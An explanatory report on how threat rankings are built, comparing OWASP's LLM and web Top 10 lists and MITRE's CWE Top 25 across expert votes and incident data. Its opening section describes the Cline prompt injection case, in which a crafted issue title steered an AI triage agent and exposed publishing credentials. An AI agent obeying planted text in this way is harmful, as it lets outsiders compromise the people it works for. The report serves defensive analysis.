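# Ranking threats to AI systems by expert opinion and by data

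## What a threat ranking is and what it can be built from

A threat ranking is a short ordered list of the dangers that its makers consider worst for a kind of system. The best-known list for AI comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish ranked lists of security risks. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built around a large language model (LLM), such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that uses tools to carry out tasks. In 2026, the practitioners who voted on that list ranked prompt injection first. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction, against the application's intent. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) ranked the same twenty candidate threats by recorded incidents, and prompt injection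 came twelfth.

Lambros and Wilson, who both help lead the OWASP list, do not conclude that the voters were wrong. The voters may have misjudged the threats, or the record may be incomplete, but the two rankings may also measure different things. To judge whether they do, we need to know what a ranking should measure.

### Threat, weakness, vulnerability, incident

Everyday speech treats these four words as near-synonyms. A case from early 2026 involving Cline, a popular AI coding assistant, shows how they differ.

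A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organization through its information systems. Most of the definitions under *threat* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, are versions of this. For example, Cline's developers used an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that people post on the project's GitHub page. The threat was that a stranger would post text that the agent would obey.

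A weakness is a type of flaw. MITRE's *About CWE* defines it as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. MITRE is the American non-profit behind the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of these types. The weakness in Cline's case, which thousands of products could share, is listed there as *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". An application has this weakness when it builds its prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish outside text from the developer's instructions.

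A vulnerability is one exploitable flaw in one product. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a type of flaw has a CWE number, while a publicly known flaw in a particular product receives a number in a separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Cline's vulnerability was in its report-sorting workflow, where a crafted issue title could steer the agent and give an attacker a path to the credentials for publishing new releases. According to a timeline from the security company Snyk, Cline added the workflow on December 21, 2025. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and published it on February 9, and Cline fixed it within 30 minutes of publication. However, several definitions in NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* equate a vulnerability with a weakness, so readers need to check what a statistic about "vulnerabilities" counts before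 comparing it with another.

An incident is a recorded event in which something went wrong, and each database sets its own threshold for what counts. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reports that on February 17, eight days after the fix, an unknown actor used a publishing credential that still worked to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. The actor had reportedly got in through the prompt injection route. The unauthorized version installed another program, OpenClaw, without the user's consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had leaked.

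Published lists mix these categories. On OWASP's list, prompt injection is a kind of attack. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, is a design weakness. Misinformation is a bad outcome, whatever its cause. The Cline case involved prompt injection, a compromised software release and arguably excessive agency, so whoever counts it has to decide which entry to count it under.

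### Who uses the lists, and for what

OWASP (2026) wrote the current edition of its list for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers. In September, OWASP (2026) announced that the edition had been downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. Lambros and Wilson say organizations use the list to decide which risks get a control, which get a test case and which get a line in an audit. Rankings and counts also influence budgets. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) complained that badly made vulnerability statistics are used to justify security spending.

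One order can hardly serve all of these purposes. For raising awareness, a threat that has not yet hurt anyone may deserve a high place because it is unfamiliar. An auditor needs items that an outsider can check. Someone with a budget wants to know what more spending would achieve, and one of the list's own leaders doubts that it can show this. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) argues that a published ranking is a poor way to allocate money because it summarizes somebody else's environment, and that a company's data on its own exposure should count for more.

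### The quantity a ranking should order

If the aim is to put the worst threats first, the natural quantity is expected harm over some period, say a year:

expected harm = exposure × chance of attack × chance of success × loss

Exposure is the number of systems that have the weakness. The chance of attack is the probability that someone tries to exploit it in a given exposed system, and the chance of success is the probability that the attempt gets past the defenses. Loss is the average damage from a successful attempt. The formula is a more detailed version of NIST's definition of risk, quoted by ND-ISAC, a threat-sharing body for the US defense industry, as typically a function of the adverse impacts of an event and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST's guide to risk assessment, as summarized by Rolling Thunder Security, covers the likelihood that an event will both occur and succeed, which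 corresponds to the chance of attack and the chance of success.

The factors are not independent. Attackers go where a weakness is common and they can gain a lot, so a change in exposure or loss will probably change the chance of attack. Loss is also an average, and for some threats a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet may account for nearly all of it.

A list meant to guide spending should rank threats by how much harm a control would remove. The largest threat may be one that nobody knows how to reduce, in which case the money does more good on a lower-ranked threat. Prompt injection may be an example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that the incident count is low because "teams fight injection hard" and fewer clean exploits reach a public database. If that is right, prompt injection could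 deserve first place in a ranking of the harm that would follow if teams stopped fighting each threat, but that ranking would not settle whether they should spend more on it. The answer also depends on whether the extra money would reduce the chance of a successful attack or the loss from one. OWASP advises teams to assume that attackers will eventually get through and to limit what the model can do, which mostly lowers the loss and does not change the chance of fooling the model.

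### What each kind of evidence measures

Nobody observes expected harm directly. The makers of rankings work from three kinds of evidence, and each covers a different part of the formula.

Prevalence data measure exposure, which is the share of tested systems that have a given weakness. A weakness can be present in most systems and still attract no attackers, or do little damage when someone exploits it.

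Incident counts reflect the first three factors multiplied together, since an incident needs an exposed system, an attempt and a success. They also depend on the chance that somebody notices and records the event, which has nothing to do with harm. A low count could therefore mean that people rarely try the attack, that defenses usually stop it, or that victims seldom report it. Some records include the loss, but a plain count leaves it out.

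Threat rankings often use vulnerability databases in place of incident records, but a CVE record shows only that someone found a flaw, not that anyone exploited it. About 95 percent of the labeled records that Lambros and Wilson used (6,297 of 6,639) came from such databases. Prompt injection is hard to record in this format. RockCyber points out that a CVE record describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, whereas prompt injection often has no version to name, no patch and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a public index page, lists just 19 vulnerabilities under prompt injection.

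Using separate sources for separate factors is an old practice. An earlier edition of NIST's guide, which TaoSecurity's *Risk, Threat, and Vulnerability 101* (2005) quotes, directed analysts to attack histories and intelligence agencies for data on threats, and to audits and security tests for data on vulnerabilities.

Experts can consider all four factors, including loss, and their judgment is the only evidence available for a threat too new to have a record. But a vote combines the factors into one number, so readers can't tell why a threat scored high. Two practitioners may give a threat the same high score, one because it happens constantly and the other because it would be ruinous if it happened.

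### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose that 1,000 companies each run one LLM application, and that someone knows the true values for a year.

| Threat | Exposed applications | Chance of attack | Chance of success | Incidents | Loss per incident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 600 | 50% | 2% | 6 | $500,000 | $3.0 million |
| Data leak | 300 | 20% | 50% | 30 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
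| Tampered component | 800 | 5% | 25% | 10 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |

Ranked by prevalence, the tampered component would come first, then prompt injection, then the data leak. Ranked by incident count, the data leak would come first, then the tampered component, then prompt injection. Ranked by expected harm, prompt injection would come first, then the tampered component, then the data leak. Each threat comes first in one ranking, even though none of the rankings contains a measurement error.

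The ranking by expected harm depends on the loss column, which can't be filled in from prevalence data or incident counts. If a successful prompt injection cost $200,000 instead of $500,000, its expected harm would be $1.2 million and it would drop from first place to last. Experts who agree on every frequency may therefore still disagree about the top of the list because they estimate the losses differently.

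If each threat has one control and all three controls cost the same, the best place to spend is where the control prevents the most harm. A control that cut the harm from prompt injection by 30 percent would save $0.9 million. Cutting the harm from data leaks by 80 percent would save $1.2 million, and cutting the harm from tampered components by 40 percent would save $0.8 million. The data leak is therefore the best place to spend, even though it ranks last by expected harm.

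### How the evidence goes wrong

Real figures contain errors. In a 2013 paper, Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin of the Open Security Foundation, who each helped maintain a large vulnerability database, described four kinds of bias that enter vulnerability data before anyone analyzes them.

Selection bias concerns what people choose to study. In August 2008, counts of symlink flaws, which involve files that point to other files, rose sharply because a single researcher had a simple method for finding them, not because software had suddenly got worse.

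Publication bias concerns how much of what researchers find gets published. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher of industrial control systems who had published many flaws, then began keeping the details private to give a new business a competitive advantage. After that, the count of published flaws could fall just because this one person had stopped publishing them.

Abstraction bias, a term the two coined, arises because databases count flaws differently. One may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives each its own. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. The AI Incident Database has five reports on the Cline case but counts it as one incident, though it involved some 4,000 downloads. Its editors also group later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" under the first.

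Measurement bias covers mistakes in analyzing and cataloguing a flaw. Analysts frequently score a vague report for the worst possible impact, which inflates severity. An advisory can also emphasize the wrong part of an incident. The one for Cline's unauthorized release, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), has a severity of "low", no CWE number, and no mention of "prompt injection", so anyone sorting advisories by their text would probably file it as a supply-chain event. Conversely, unrelated flaws can be listed as prompt injection. The 17 records at vuln.today's *CWE-1427* include a flaw in a Johnson Controls installer that lets an attacker substitute a malicious file for a legitimate one. It has no evident connection with language models and was most likely listed there because of a one-digit slip, since CWE-427 is the number for search-path flaws.

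A bias can change a ranking only if it affects some threats more than others. If public records included half the incidents of each type in the invented example, the counts would be 15, 5 and 3, and the order would stay the same. If they included one in five data leaks but four in five tampered components, the counts for those two threats would be 6 and 8, and they would change places. Christey and Martin thought accurate statistics were very difficult but not impossible to produce, and they gave examples of each bias without estimating its size.

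Expert votes have their own biases, and Lambros and Wilson name three. Availability is judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so a practitioner who has read several write-ups of the Cline case may overrate similar attacks. Recency is giving extra weight to the latest events, so a vote held in March 2026 might have come out differently from one held in January. Anchoring is staying too close to a starting point, in this case last year's list. Prompt injection has now come first three times in a row, which would be expected if voters were anchored, but also if it had been the worst threat all along. Lambros and Wilson don't measure any of these biases, so the effect on the 2026 vote is unknown.

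Availability also links the two kinds of evidence, because practitioners and incident databases both draw largely on published reports of attacks. RockCyber recommends spending first where the expert vote and the incident record agree, because it treats them as independent evidence. To the extent that both reflect the same publicity, their agreement is weaker support than independent evidence would be.

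## The OWASP Top 10 for web applications, built from test data and a survey

OWASP published its first Top 10, a list for web applications, in 2003, two decades before its first list for LLM applications. Over the web list's eight editions, OWASP has mixed opinion and data in very different proportions, and it has usually explained why it changed the mix.

### Opinion first, then CVE counts

Volunteers based the first edition on their own judgment. In *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) quoted the project's chair, Mark Curphey, as describing the aim as capturing "our collective wisdom". Jeff Williams ran Aspect Security, a consultancy that still sponsored the project in 2007. According to CRN's *Group Names Top Web Application Flaws*, the volunteers took the format from a top 20 list of network vulnerabilities by SANS, a security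 training organization.

OWASP (2004) listed its ten entries in no particular order because, it wrote, no reliable statistics about web application security existed and nobody could tell which entries carried the most total risk. A later OWASP page, *Top 10 2013/ProjectMethodology*, says the 2003 edition started from MITRE's CVE data. Both accounts could be true if the volunteers looked at the CVE counts and didn't trust them.

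The 2007 edition did rely on those counts. OWASP's *Top 10 2007-Methodology* (2007) explains that the ten entries were distilled from MITRE's 2006 figures, which sorted CVE records by type of flaw. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run a malicious script in another visitor's browser, came first in both the data and the list. Further down, OWASP overrode the data. Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user never intended, was 36th in MITRE's figures, but OWASP ranked it fifth because it thought the flaw was more common than the data implied. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* also noted a gap in the statistics for this flaw. Buffer overflows held fourth, eighth and tenth place in the data under separate headings, but OWASP left them out because other security groups already covered them.

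OWASP admitted that this method favored whatever security researchers happened to discover. The CVE catalogue was also poorly suited to the purpose because it covered open-source and commercial products, and a flaw in a custom application, such as a bank's own website, seldom gets a CVE number. For this reason, Siles (2008), in *Quick Analysis of the 2007 Web Application Security Statistics*, preferred a rival set of statistics that came from custom web applications.

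For the 2010 and 2013 editions, OWASP scored each entry on four factors: how common the flaw is, how easily an attacker can find it, how easily they can exploit it, and how much technical damage follows. The scores ran from 1 to 3, except that cross-site scripting got a 4 for being so common. Only the scores for how common a flaw is came from data, which seven companies, including HP, Veracode and Aspect Security itself, supplied for 2013. OWASP ranked the flaws within each company's data and then combined the rankings, which should have kept one very large supplier from outweighing the rest. OWASP set the other three factors by professional opinion and sometimes adjusted the result. In 2013, for example, it gave vulnerable software libraries a separate entry because it thought the problem deserved more attention.

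### The 2017 dispute over "Insufficient Attack Protection"

In April 2017, OWASP released a draft of its next edition. The draft used 11 datasets, eight from consultancies and three from product vendors, according to GBHackers. It merged two older entries on access control and dropped one on redirects, which made room for "Underprotected APIs" and "Insufficient Attack Protection", numbered A7. Under A7, every application was expected to detect, respond to and block attacks. TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update* reported that A7 drew most of the controversy.

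The blog post *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released* (2017) alleged that Contrast Security had lobbied for A7 while selling a product that met the new requirement. Jeff Williams, who had started the list with Wichers, was a cofounder of Contrast. The company's marketing added to the appearance of a conflict of interest by promoting its tools for protecting APIs alongside its account of what was new in the 2017 list.

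Contrast Security's reply, *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, acknowledged the strong feelings and noted that respected people stood on both sides. *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* (2017), written by an outsider, made a better case for the entry. It expressed mixed feelings about the lack of statistics but asked how anyone could collect them, since no scanner reports that an application failed to block it during a test. Its only evidence was the writer's own experience of very rarely encountering active protection. In answer to the charge of vendor interest, the post argued that open-source firewalls could do the job and that nobody had dismissed the push for two-factor login as a sales pitch for token makers.

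Waratek asked OWASP to remove A7, even though it sold the same kind of product as Contrast and could have expected to gain from the entry. It argued that lacking a product is not a vulnerability in the usual sense, and it wanted a replacement based on quantifiable data.

The final edition, OWASP (2017), dropped attack protection, as its critics had wanted. It put cross-site scripting at A7 and "Insufficient Logging & Monitoring" at A10. In Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026), Tanya Janca, who joined the team in 2025, recalled that the community had objected to an entry that had no data behind it and looked like vendor interference, and that OWASP had to redo the list and change its team.

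Like the old A7, the new A10 concerned applications that fail to notice an attack, which scanners can't measure. But keeping logs doesn't require a particular product, and the entry no longer depended on one company's word, because OWASP had by then reopened its call for data and surveyed practitioners. OWASP has combined a data call with a survey ever since. Andrew van der Stock, its executive director, told IBM that the thinking behind the 2021 edition began with an open two-day session in 2017.

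### Counting applications instead of findings

The 2017 edition also introduced the incidence rate, which OWASP still uses. It is the share of tested applications that have at least one instance of a given weakness.

Suppose testers examine 100 applications. One has 1,000 instances of flaw A, and 30 others have one instance each of flaw B. A raw count makes A look far more common. The incidence rate, which is the share of applications with the flaw, is 1 percent for A and 30 percent for B, so the next application is more likely to have B.

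Raw counts also depend on whether a person or a tool does the testing. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains that a human tester tends to report a recurring flaw once, while an automated tool lists every instance. Ranking flaws by total findings would therefore place those that tools can detect above those that only people find. An incidence rate counts each affected application once, whether it has four instances of a flaw or 4,000.

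The incidence rate does not reflect how many instances of a flaw an application has, although an application with 4,000 instances takes longer to repair and offers an attacker more ways in. The rate is also zero for any flaw that tools miss altogether.

### How OWASP built the 2025 edition

OWASP asked contributors how many applications they had tested in each year since 2021 and how many of those had at least one instance of each CWE. Twelve named organizations and several anonymous ones sent data on more than 2.8 million applications. The 2021 edition used data from thirteen contributors on 515,000 applications.

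Most of the named contributors, including Veracode, Semgrep, Sonar and Contrast Security, sell security testing or protection. This can bias the data even when everyone acts in good faith, because the applications belong to organizations that pay for testing or at least use a vendor's tools, and each vendor finds the flaws that its product looks for. Large contributors can also dominate the pooled data. In a hypothetical case, a scanning company tests 2 million applications and finds a flaw in 1 percent of them, while a consultancy tests 1,000 by hand and finds it in 40 percent. The pooled rate is 1.02 percent, so the consultancy's results barely affect it. In its data plan, OWASP promised to normalize the figures so that human-led and tool-led tests could be compared, and to treat data from unknown senders as unverified, but it did not specify how much weight each contributor would get.

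The data contained 589 CWEs, up from almost 400 in 2021 and about 30 in 2017. The team spent several months sorting them into groups and ended with 248 CWEs in ten categories. The smallest categories have five and the largest has 40, which was the cap. Grouping may look like an invitation to fiddle, but the alternative is worse. OWASP (2025) keeps a site on how it makes the list, and there Brian Glas, who handles much of the data, showed what the 2021 edition might have looked like as a ranking of single CWEs. First came "Reachable Assertion", a check in the code that an attacker can trigger, usually to crash the program. "Divide by Zero" came second, and "Known Vulns" appeared twice. Glas judged such a list no use for awareness or training. (MITRE does rank single weaknesses, in its CWE Top 25.)

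Incidence measures only how common a weakness is. In 2017, the OWASP team relied on its own experience to judge how easy a weakness is to exploit and how much damage it does. Since 2021, OWASP has taken both ratings from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which assigns numerical scores to CVE records. For 2025, the team drew on about 175,000 records that link a CVE to a CWE and averaged the scores for each CWE. It used CVSS version 3 scores where a record had them and version 2 scores otherwise.

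Impact scores average almost a point and a half higher in version 3 than in version 2, according to OWASP. Two equally damaging weaknesses might each score 2.5 under version 2 and 4.0 under version 3. If 90 percent of the records for the first have version 3 scores, its average is 3.85. If only 30 percent of the records for the second do, its average is 2.95. The first looks worse only because more of its records use the version 3 formula, and OWASP describes no correction for this. The scores also come from published products, so the mismatch of 2007 remains in this half of the calculation.

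It is unclear how the team then combined incidence, exploitability and impact, and OWASP's method page gives no formula that would let an outsider recompute the order. For 2021, the team agreed to use the highest incidence rate in each group to help set the order. The 2025 ranking does not follow the average incidence rates OWASP published. Broken access control ranked first with 3.73 percent, security misconfiguration second with 3.00 percent, and cryptographic failures fourth with 3.80 percent.

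The survey came last, with Brown (2025) inviting responses in *OWASP Top 10 Community Survey* on September 26, 2025, about six weeks before the draft appeared. According to the press article *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*, 221 people took part.

Accounts of the edition differ on how many categories the data decided, partly because OWASP's method page gives two numbers, 12 and eight. The numbers are compatible because they describe different steps. The team used the data to rank 12 candidate categories and to fill eight of the ten places on the final list. The survey decided the other two.

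Invicti's *OWASP Top 10* identifies those two as software supply chain failures and logging failures, and OWASP's notes on both entries mention the vote. However, the press article reports that Glas credited the survey, not the data, with putting a third category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", on the list. OWASP's note on that entry doesn't mention a vote, so supply chain and logging remain the better-supported answer.

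In 2021 the two survey entries ranked ninth and tenth. In 2025 supply chain failures ranked third, with the fewest occurrences in the data of any category but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. Its high rank must come from either those scores or the survey vote, and OWASP doesn't explain which.

### What "100%" means for broken access control

Broken access control means an application lets people see or do things they have no right to. It ranked first in the OWASP Top 10 in both 2021 and 2025, and its figures have caused much confusion.

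OWASP wrote in its text on the category that testing had found some form of the flaw in "100% of the applications tested". Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* presented this as an even wilder statistic than the 3.73 percent. The blog post *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026) repeats the claim but also reproduces the scores that undermine it.

| Figure for broken access control, 2025 | Value | What it measures |
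|---|---|---|
| Highest coverage | 100% | For at least one of the 40 CWEs, the share of applications that testers checked |
| Average coverage | 42.93% | The share that testers checked for a typical CWE in the group |
| Highest incidence rate | 20.15% | How often testers found the most common CWE |
| Average incidence rate | 3.74% | How often testers found a typical CWE |

The 100 percent is almost certainly the coverage figure, and OWASP appears to have written "found" in 2025 where it meant "tested". In the equivalent sentence in 2021, OWASP wrote that 94 percent of applications "were tested for" some form of broken access control.

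The literal reading cannot be right, because OWASP lists 1,839,701 occurrences for the category across 2.8 million applications. Contributors reported only how many applications had each CWE, so an application with three of the category's CWEs counts as three occurrences. Even if no application had more than one, at most 66 percent of the applications would have a recorded flaw of this kind.

The 3.73 percent is probably an average over the 40 CWEs, although OWASP describes it as the share of applications with one or more of them. That share can hardly be below 4 percent when a single CWE reached 20 percent. If the figure is an average, multiplying it by 40 CWEs, 2.8 million applications and the average coverage should give roughly the total number of occurrences. The result is about 1.8 million, very close to the number OWASP lists. The share of applications with at least one recorded access-control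 flaw, which OWASP hasn't published, is therefore probably well above 3.73 percent and cannot be more than 66 percent.

The true share may be much higher, because testers checked a typical application for only about 17 of the 40 CWEs. Janca mentions a colleague, Katie Paxton-Fear, who tests APIs by hand and has found an authorization flaw in every one she has tested in her career. One specialist's record is not a representative sample, but it suggests that the flaws found depend heavily on the tester.

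### Why the authors keep a survey

Glas told the press that a purely data-driven list would be inaccurate because it would reflect only the past. Before a new kind of flaw shows up in the test data, researchers have to identify it, work out a test for it, build the test into tools and run them on many applications. OWASP says this can take anywhere from weeks to years, and expects that some risks will never be testable at scale. It uses the survey to catch both the risks that don't yet appear in the data and those that can't be tested at scale.

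Logging is the clearest case of a risk that tests miss, because an application that keeps no record of failed logins looks the same from outside as one that does. OWASP expects the category always to be underrepresented in the data. Logging came third in the 2021 survey but still got one of the two survey places, because outdated components, which came second, had enough test data to qualify without the survey. Voters chose logging again in 2025.

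The vote for server-side request forgery (SSRF), which makes a server fetch an address that the attacker chose, is harder to judge. SSRF came first in the 2021 survey and took tenth place on the list. Its test coverage was above average, but its incidence rate was still relatively low. The voters may have seen a problem coming, or known that a rare flaw does great damage, since its exploit and impact scores were also above average. They may equally have been reacting to well-known attacks. Newer data in the next edition could have helped to settle this, but OWASP had by then merged SSRF into broken access control, and the published averages no longer show its rate separately.

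The survey also has weaknesses. Its 221 respondents chose to answer an open call, so they may not resemble practitioners in general. The team also chose what to ask them about, drawing on current trends and on weaknesses just outside the top ten. Janca recalled that she knew the data could not fully support the supply chain category, so she proposed asking the community instead. By her account, all the respondents agreed. Because the team already favored the category, this agreement is weaker evidence than a result the team had not expected.

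The 2025 edition departs furthest from the data in a note on AI-generated code. The note, titled "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code ('Vibe Coding')", appears in a short section of further concerns after the ten ranked entries. Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language requests, often with little review. Janca pushed for the note, but her colleagues objected that nothing in the dataset supported it. After 2017, they were also nervous about how the community would react to another entry without data. They agreed to leave it unranked and state that the data was missing.

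Contributors report which CWEs an application has, and may add its programming language, industry and region, but the form has no field for whether a person or an AI wrote the code. More data of the same kind would therefore not have shown which flaws came from AI-written code. Janca would like companies to share their internal reports on security incidents, which could show who or what introduced a flaw and how an attacker used it. She doubts that many would agree, and she finds that most of her consulting clients keep no such data.

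### How grouping moves the ranks

OWASP ranks groups of weaknesses, so the order depends on how it groups them. The effect of merging two categories also depends on how OWASP scores a category. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one category has two weaknesses with incidence rates of 10 and 6 percent, a second has one at 2 percent, and a third has one at 7 percent. If categories are scored by average rate, the first category ranks highest at 8 percent. Merging the second category into it lowers its average to 6 percent, and the third category then ranks highest. If categories are scored by highest rate, the first category ranks highest at 10 percent both before and after the merger.

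Each category is scored by the highest rate among its weaknesses (CWEs), so a merger can never lower a category's score. Large categories have an advantage because each extra CWE is another chance at a high rate. Broken access control has 40 CWEs, while supply chain failures and logging failures have five each.

Adding SSRF to broken access control probably did little to keep that category in first place, at least if the highest rate still matters much to the ranking, because SSRF was uncommon in the 2021 data and access control already ranked first without it. The merger had a clearer effect at the bottom of the list, where removing SSRF, tenth in 2021, made room for "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". Merging two access-control entries had similarly made room for a new entry in the 2017 draft.

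Merging categories also makes editions hard to compare. OWASP moved cross-site scripting into the injection category in 2021, and SSRF and cross-site request forgery now sit inside broken access control. Janca is pleased that the three no longer have their own entries, and she credits the industry with responding to the list. The industry may well have made progress, but the loss of separate entries isn't evidence that these flaws became rarer. The injection category now combines cross-site scripting, which OWASP describes as frequent but low in impact, with attacks on databases that are infrequent but high in impact, so an average over the category doesn't describe either one.

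The team had to make a choice of this kind for the last place in 2025. They first considered a category for poor code quality, but Janca rejected it because it covered everything and the only advice it allowed was to write better code. They split it up, and two of the parts, poor error handling and a lack of resilience, were almost tied in a dataset of millions of results. Janca argued for error handling because fixing it would also solve most resilience problems, while fixing resilience would not improve error handling. Her colleagues agreed, and they put resilience in the unranked section with AI-generated code.

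## The CWE Top 25, from expert ratings to a formula

OWASP has nearly always mixed opinion with data, so its web list can't show how far rankings based on each alone would differ. MITRE's CWE Top 25, which ranks single weaknesses across all kinds of software, allows a better comparison. Experts alone set its order from 2009 to 2011. Since the next edition, in 2019, MITRE has computed the order from CVE records.

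### Ratings for importance and prevalence

The first edition came from discussion rather than a vote. SANS, the training organization, proposed the list in October 2008. According to MITRE's *Process* (2009), MITRE drafted 25 entries, with 17 more for debate, and sent three drafts to a group that grew to 41 people from 35 organizations. About half the group commented on the first draft.

For the second edition, 28 organizations rated each of 41 nominated weaknesses from 1 to 4 for importance and from 1 to 4 for prevalence. MITRE multiplied each voter's two ratings and added up the products, as its *2010 CWE/SANS Top 25* (2010) explains. If one voter gave a weakness 4 and 3 and another gave it 2 and 3, it got 12 + 6 = 18 points. The organizers asked about "importance" because participants disagreed so much about severity. For example, an error message that reveals too much does little damage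 by itself, but several people wanted it on the list because it matters for layered defense.

The 2011 ballot, which again had 28 voters, also asked how likely attackers were to exploit each weakness. MITRE converted every ballot into scores out of 100 and averaged them. Importance had the most influence on the result, followed by prevalence and then likelihood of exploitation, according to MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2011).

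With so few voters, small gaps between entries mean little. Fifth and sixth place in 2011 were 0.1 points apart, and seventh and eighth had the same score. In 2010, one weakness missed the list by two points, a gap that a single voter could have closed by raising one rating by one step. The 2010 limit on top ratings had little effect on the list. Each voter could give at most four on each scale, and many disliked this, so the organizers recalculated the results using the ballots that had ignored the limit. The top five stayed in place and only one entry would have left the list. A different set of voters might still have produced a different list.

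MITRE relied on opinion because it thought the public statistics were too coarse. Its *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Questions & Answers* (2011) pointed out that a quarter of the records in MITRE's CVE trends report for 2006 either lacked information or fitted none of the report's 37 flaw types.

### The formula

In 2019 MITRE replaced the ballot with about 25,000 CVE records from 2017 and 2018. MITRE's *2019 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Errors* (2019) presented the new approach as objective and repeatable. The formula is still the same in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025):

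score = normalized frequency × normalized mean severity × 100

Frequency is the number of CVE records that analysts have assigned to a weakness. Mean severity is the average CVSS score of those records, on a scale that ends at 10. Normalizing puts both on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalized frequency = (records for this weakness − fewest for any weakness) ÷ (most for any weakness − fewest)

normalized mean severity = (average for this weakness − lowest score of any record) ÷ (highest score of any record − lowest)

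Suppose counts range from 0 to 8,000 and severity from 3 to 9.5. Weakness A has 5,000 records with an average severity of 5.5. Its normalized frequency is 5,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.625, its normalized severity is 2.5 ÷ 6.5 = 0.385, and its score is 24.0. Weakness B has 500 records with an average severity of 9.0, so its score is 0.0625 × 0.923 × 100 = 5.8. Even if every record for B had the maximum severity of 9.5, B would score only 6.3. With its average severity still at 9.0, B would need about 2,080 records to match A's score.

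For the 2025 list, MITRE used only records with CVSS 3.0 or 3.1 scores. This avoided the distortion OWASP introduced into its web list by mixing CVSS versions 2 and 3.

### What moved between 2011 and 2019

Only nine weaknesses appear on both the last expert list and the first computed one.

| Weakness | Rank in 2011 | Rank in 2019 | Records, 2017–2018 | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1 | 6 | 977 | 9.1 |
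| Operating system command injection | 2 | 11 | 486 | 8.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 2 | 3,430 | 5.8 |
| Hard-coded credentials | 7 | 19 | 215 | 8.8 |
| Unrestricted file upload | 9 | 16 | 239 | 8.5 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 12 | 9 | 693 | 8.4 |
| Path traversal | 13 | 10 | 759 | 7.3 |
| Incorrect permissions | 17 | 15 | 334 | 7.4 |
| Integer overflow | 24 | 8 | 867 | 7.7 |

The four with the highest average severity fell, and the other five rose. The change of method would produce this pattern, because the voters' scores depended most on importance and the new scores depend mostly on record counts. The 2019 order of these nine matches the order of their record counts, except that path traversal and cross-site request forgery are swapped. Eight years of change in software may also have contributed. SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, made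 up more than 5 percent of CVE records in 2008 and 2009 but only about 4 percent in 2017 and 2018. But that decline is modest, and most of the entries that overtook SQL injection were ones that voters had not rated under the same name.

Those new entries were partly due to how weaknesses were labelled. The CWE catalogue is a hierarchy, with broad classes above more specific weaknesses. In 2019, CWE-119, a class for memory errors, ranked first, and CWE-20, "Improper Input Validation", ranked third. The organizers of the 2010 vote had kept both off the ballot, CWE-119 because it was too broad and CWE-20 because they preferred to treat input validation as a remedy. The classic buffer overflow, third in 2011, dropped off the list in 2019 even though its parent, CWE-119, came first. Wheeler (2019), in *CWE Top 25 for 2019*, found it odd that the top entry was also the parent of the fifth and the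 twelfth.

The method also explains why several design flaws disappeared from the list. Missing encryption was eighth in 2011, unnecessary privileges 11th and weak cryptographic algorithms 19th, but none made even the top 40 in 2019. A web application can have dozens of cross-site scripting flaws, each with its own record, while its choice of a weak algorithm is a single flaw.

The rise of use after free is more likely to reflect a real change. In this weakness, a program keeps using memory it has already released. It ranked 36th of 41 nominees in 2010, when MITRE noted that it was "Likely on the rise in future years", and seventh in 2019. MITRE attributed the rise to attackers' growing ability to exploit it.

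Other changes lie somewhere in between. Null pointer dereference, which usually just crashes a program, went from 32nd in the 2010 vote to 14th in 2019. MITRE credited the spread of fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program malformed input, so researchers may have been finding more of these flaws without programmers making more of them. Out-of-bounds read, where a program reads memory beyond the area it should, came fifth in 2019. MITRE pointed to better detection after the Heartbleed bug, but its own relabeling probably helped too, because analysts previously couldn't choose this weakness and had filed such flaws under CWE-119.

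The change from opinion to data therefore coincided with changes in software, detection and labels. To separate their effects properly, someone would have to run the 2019 formula on the records available to the 2011 voters. Still, the split among the nine shared entries is good evidence that the formula gives severity less weight than the voters did.

### The NIST criticism

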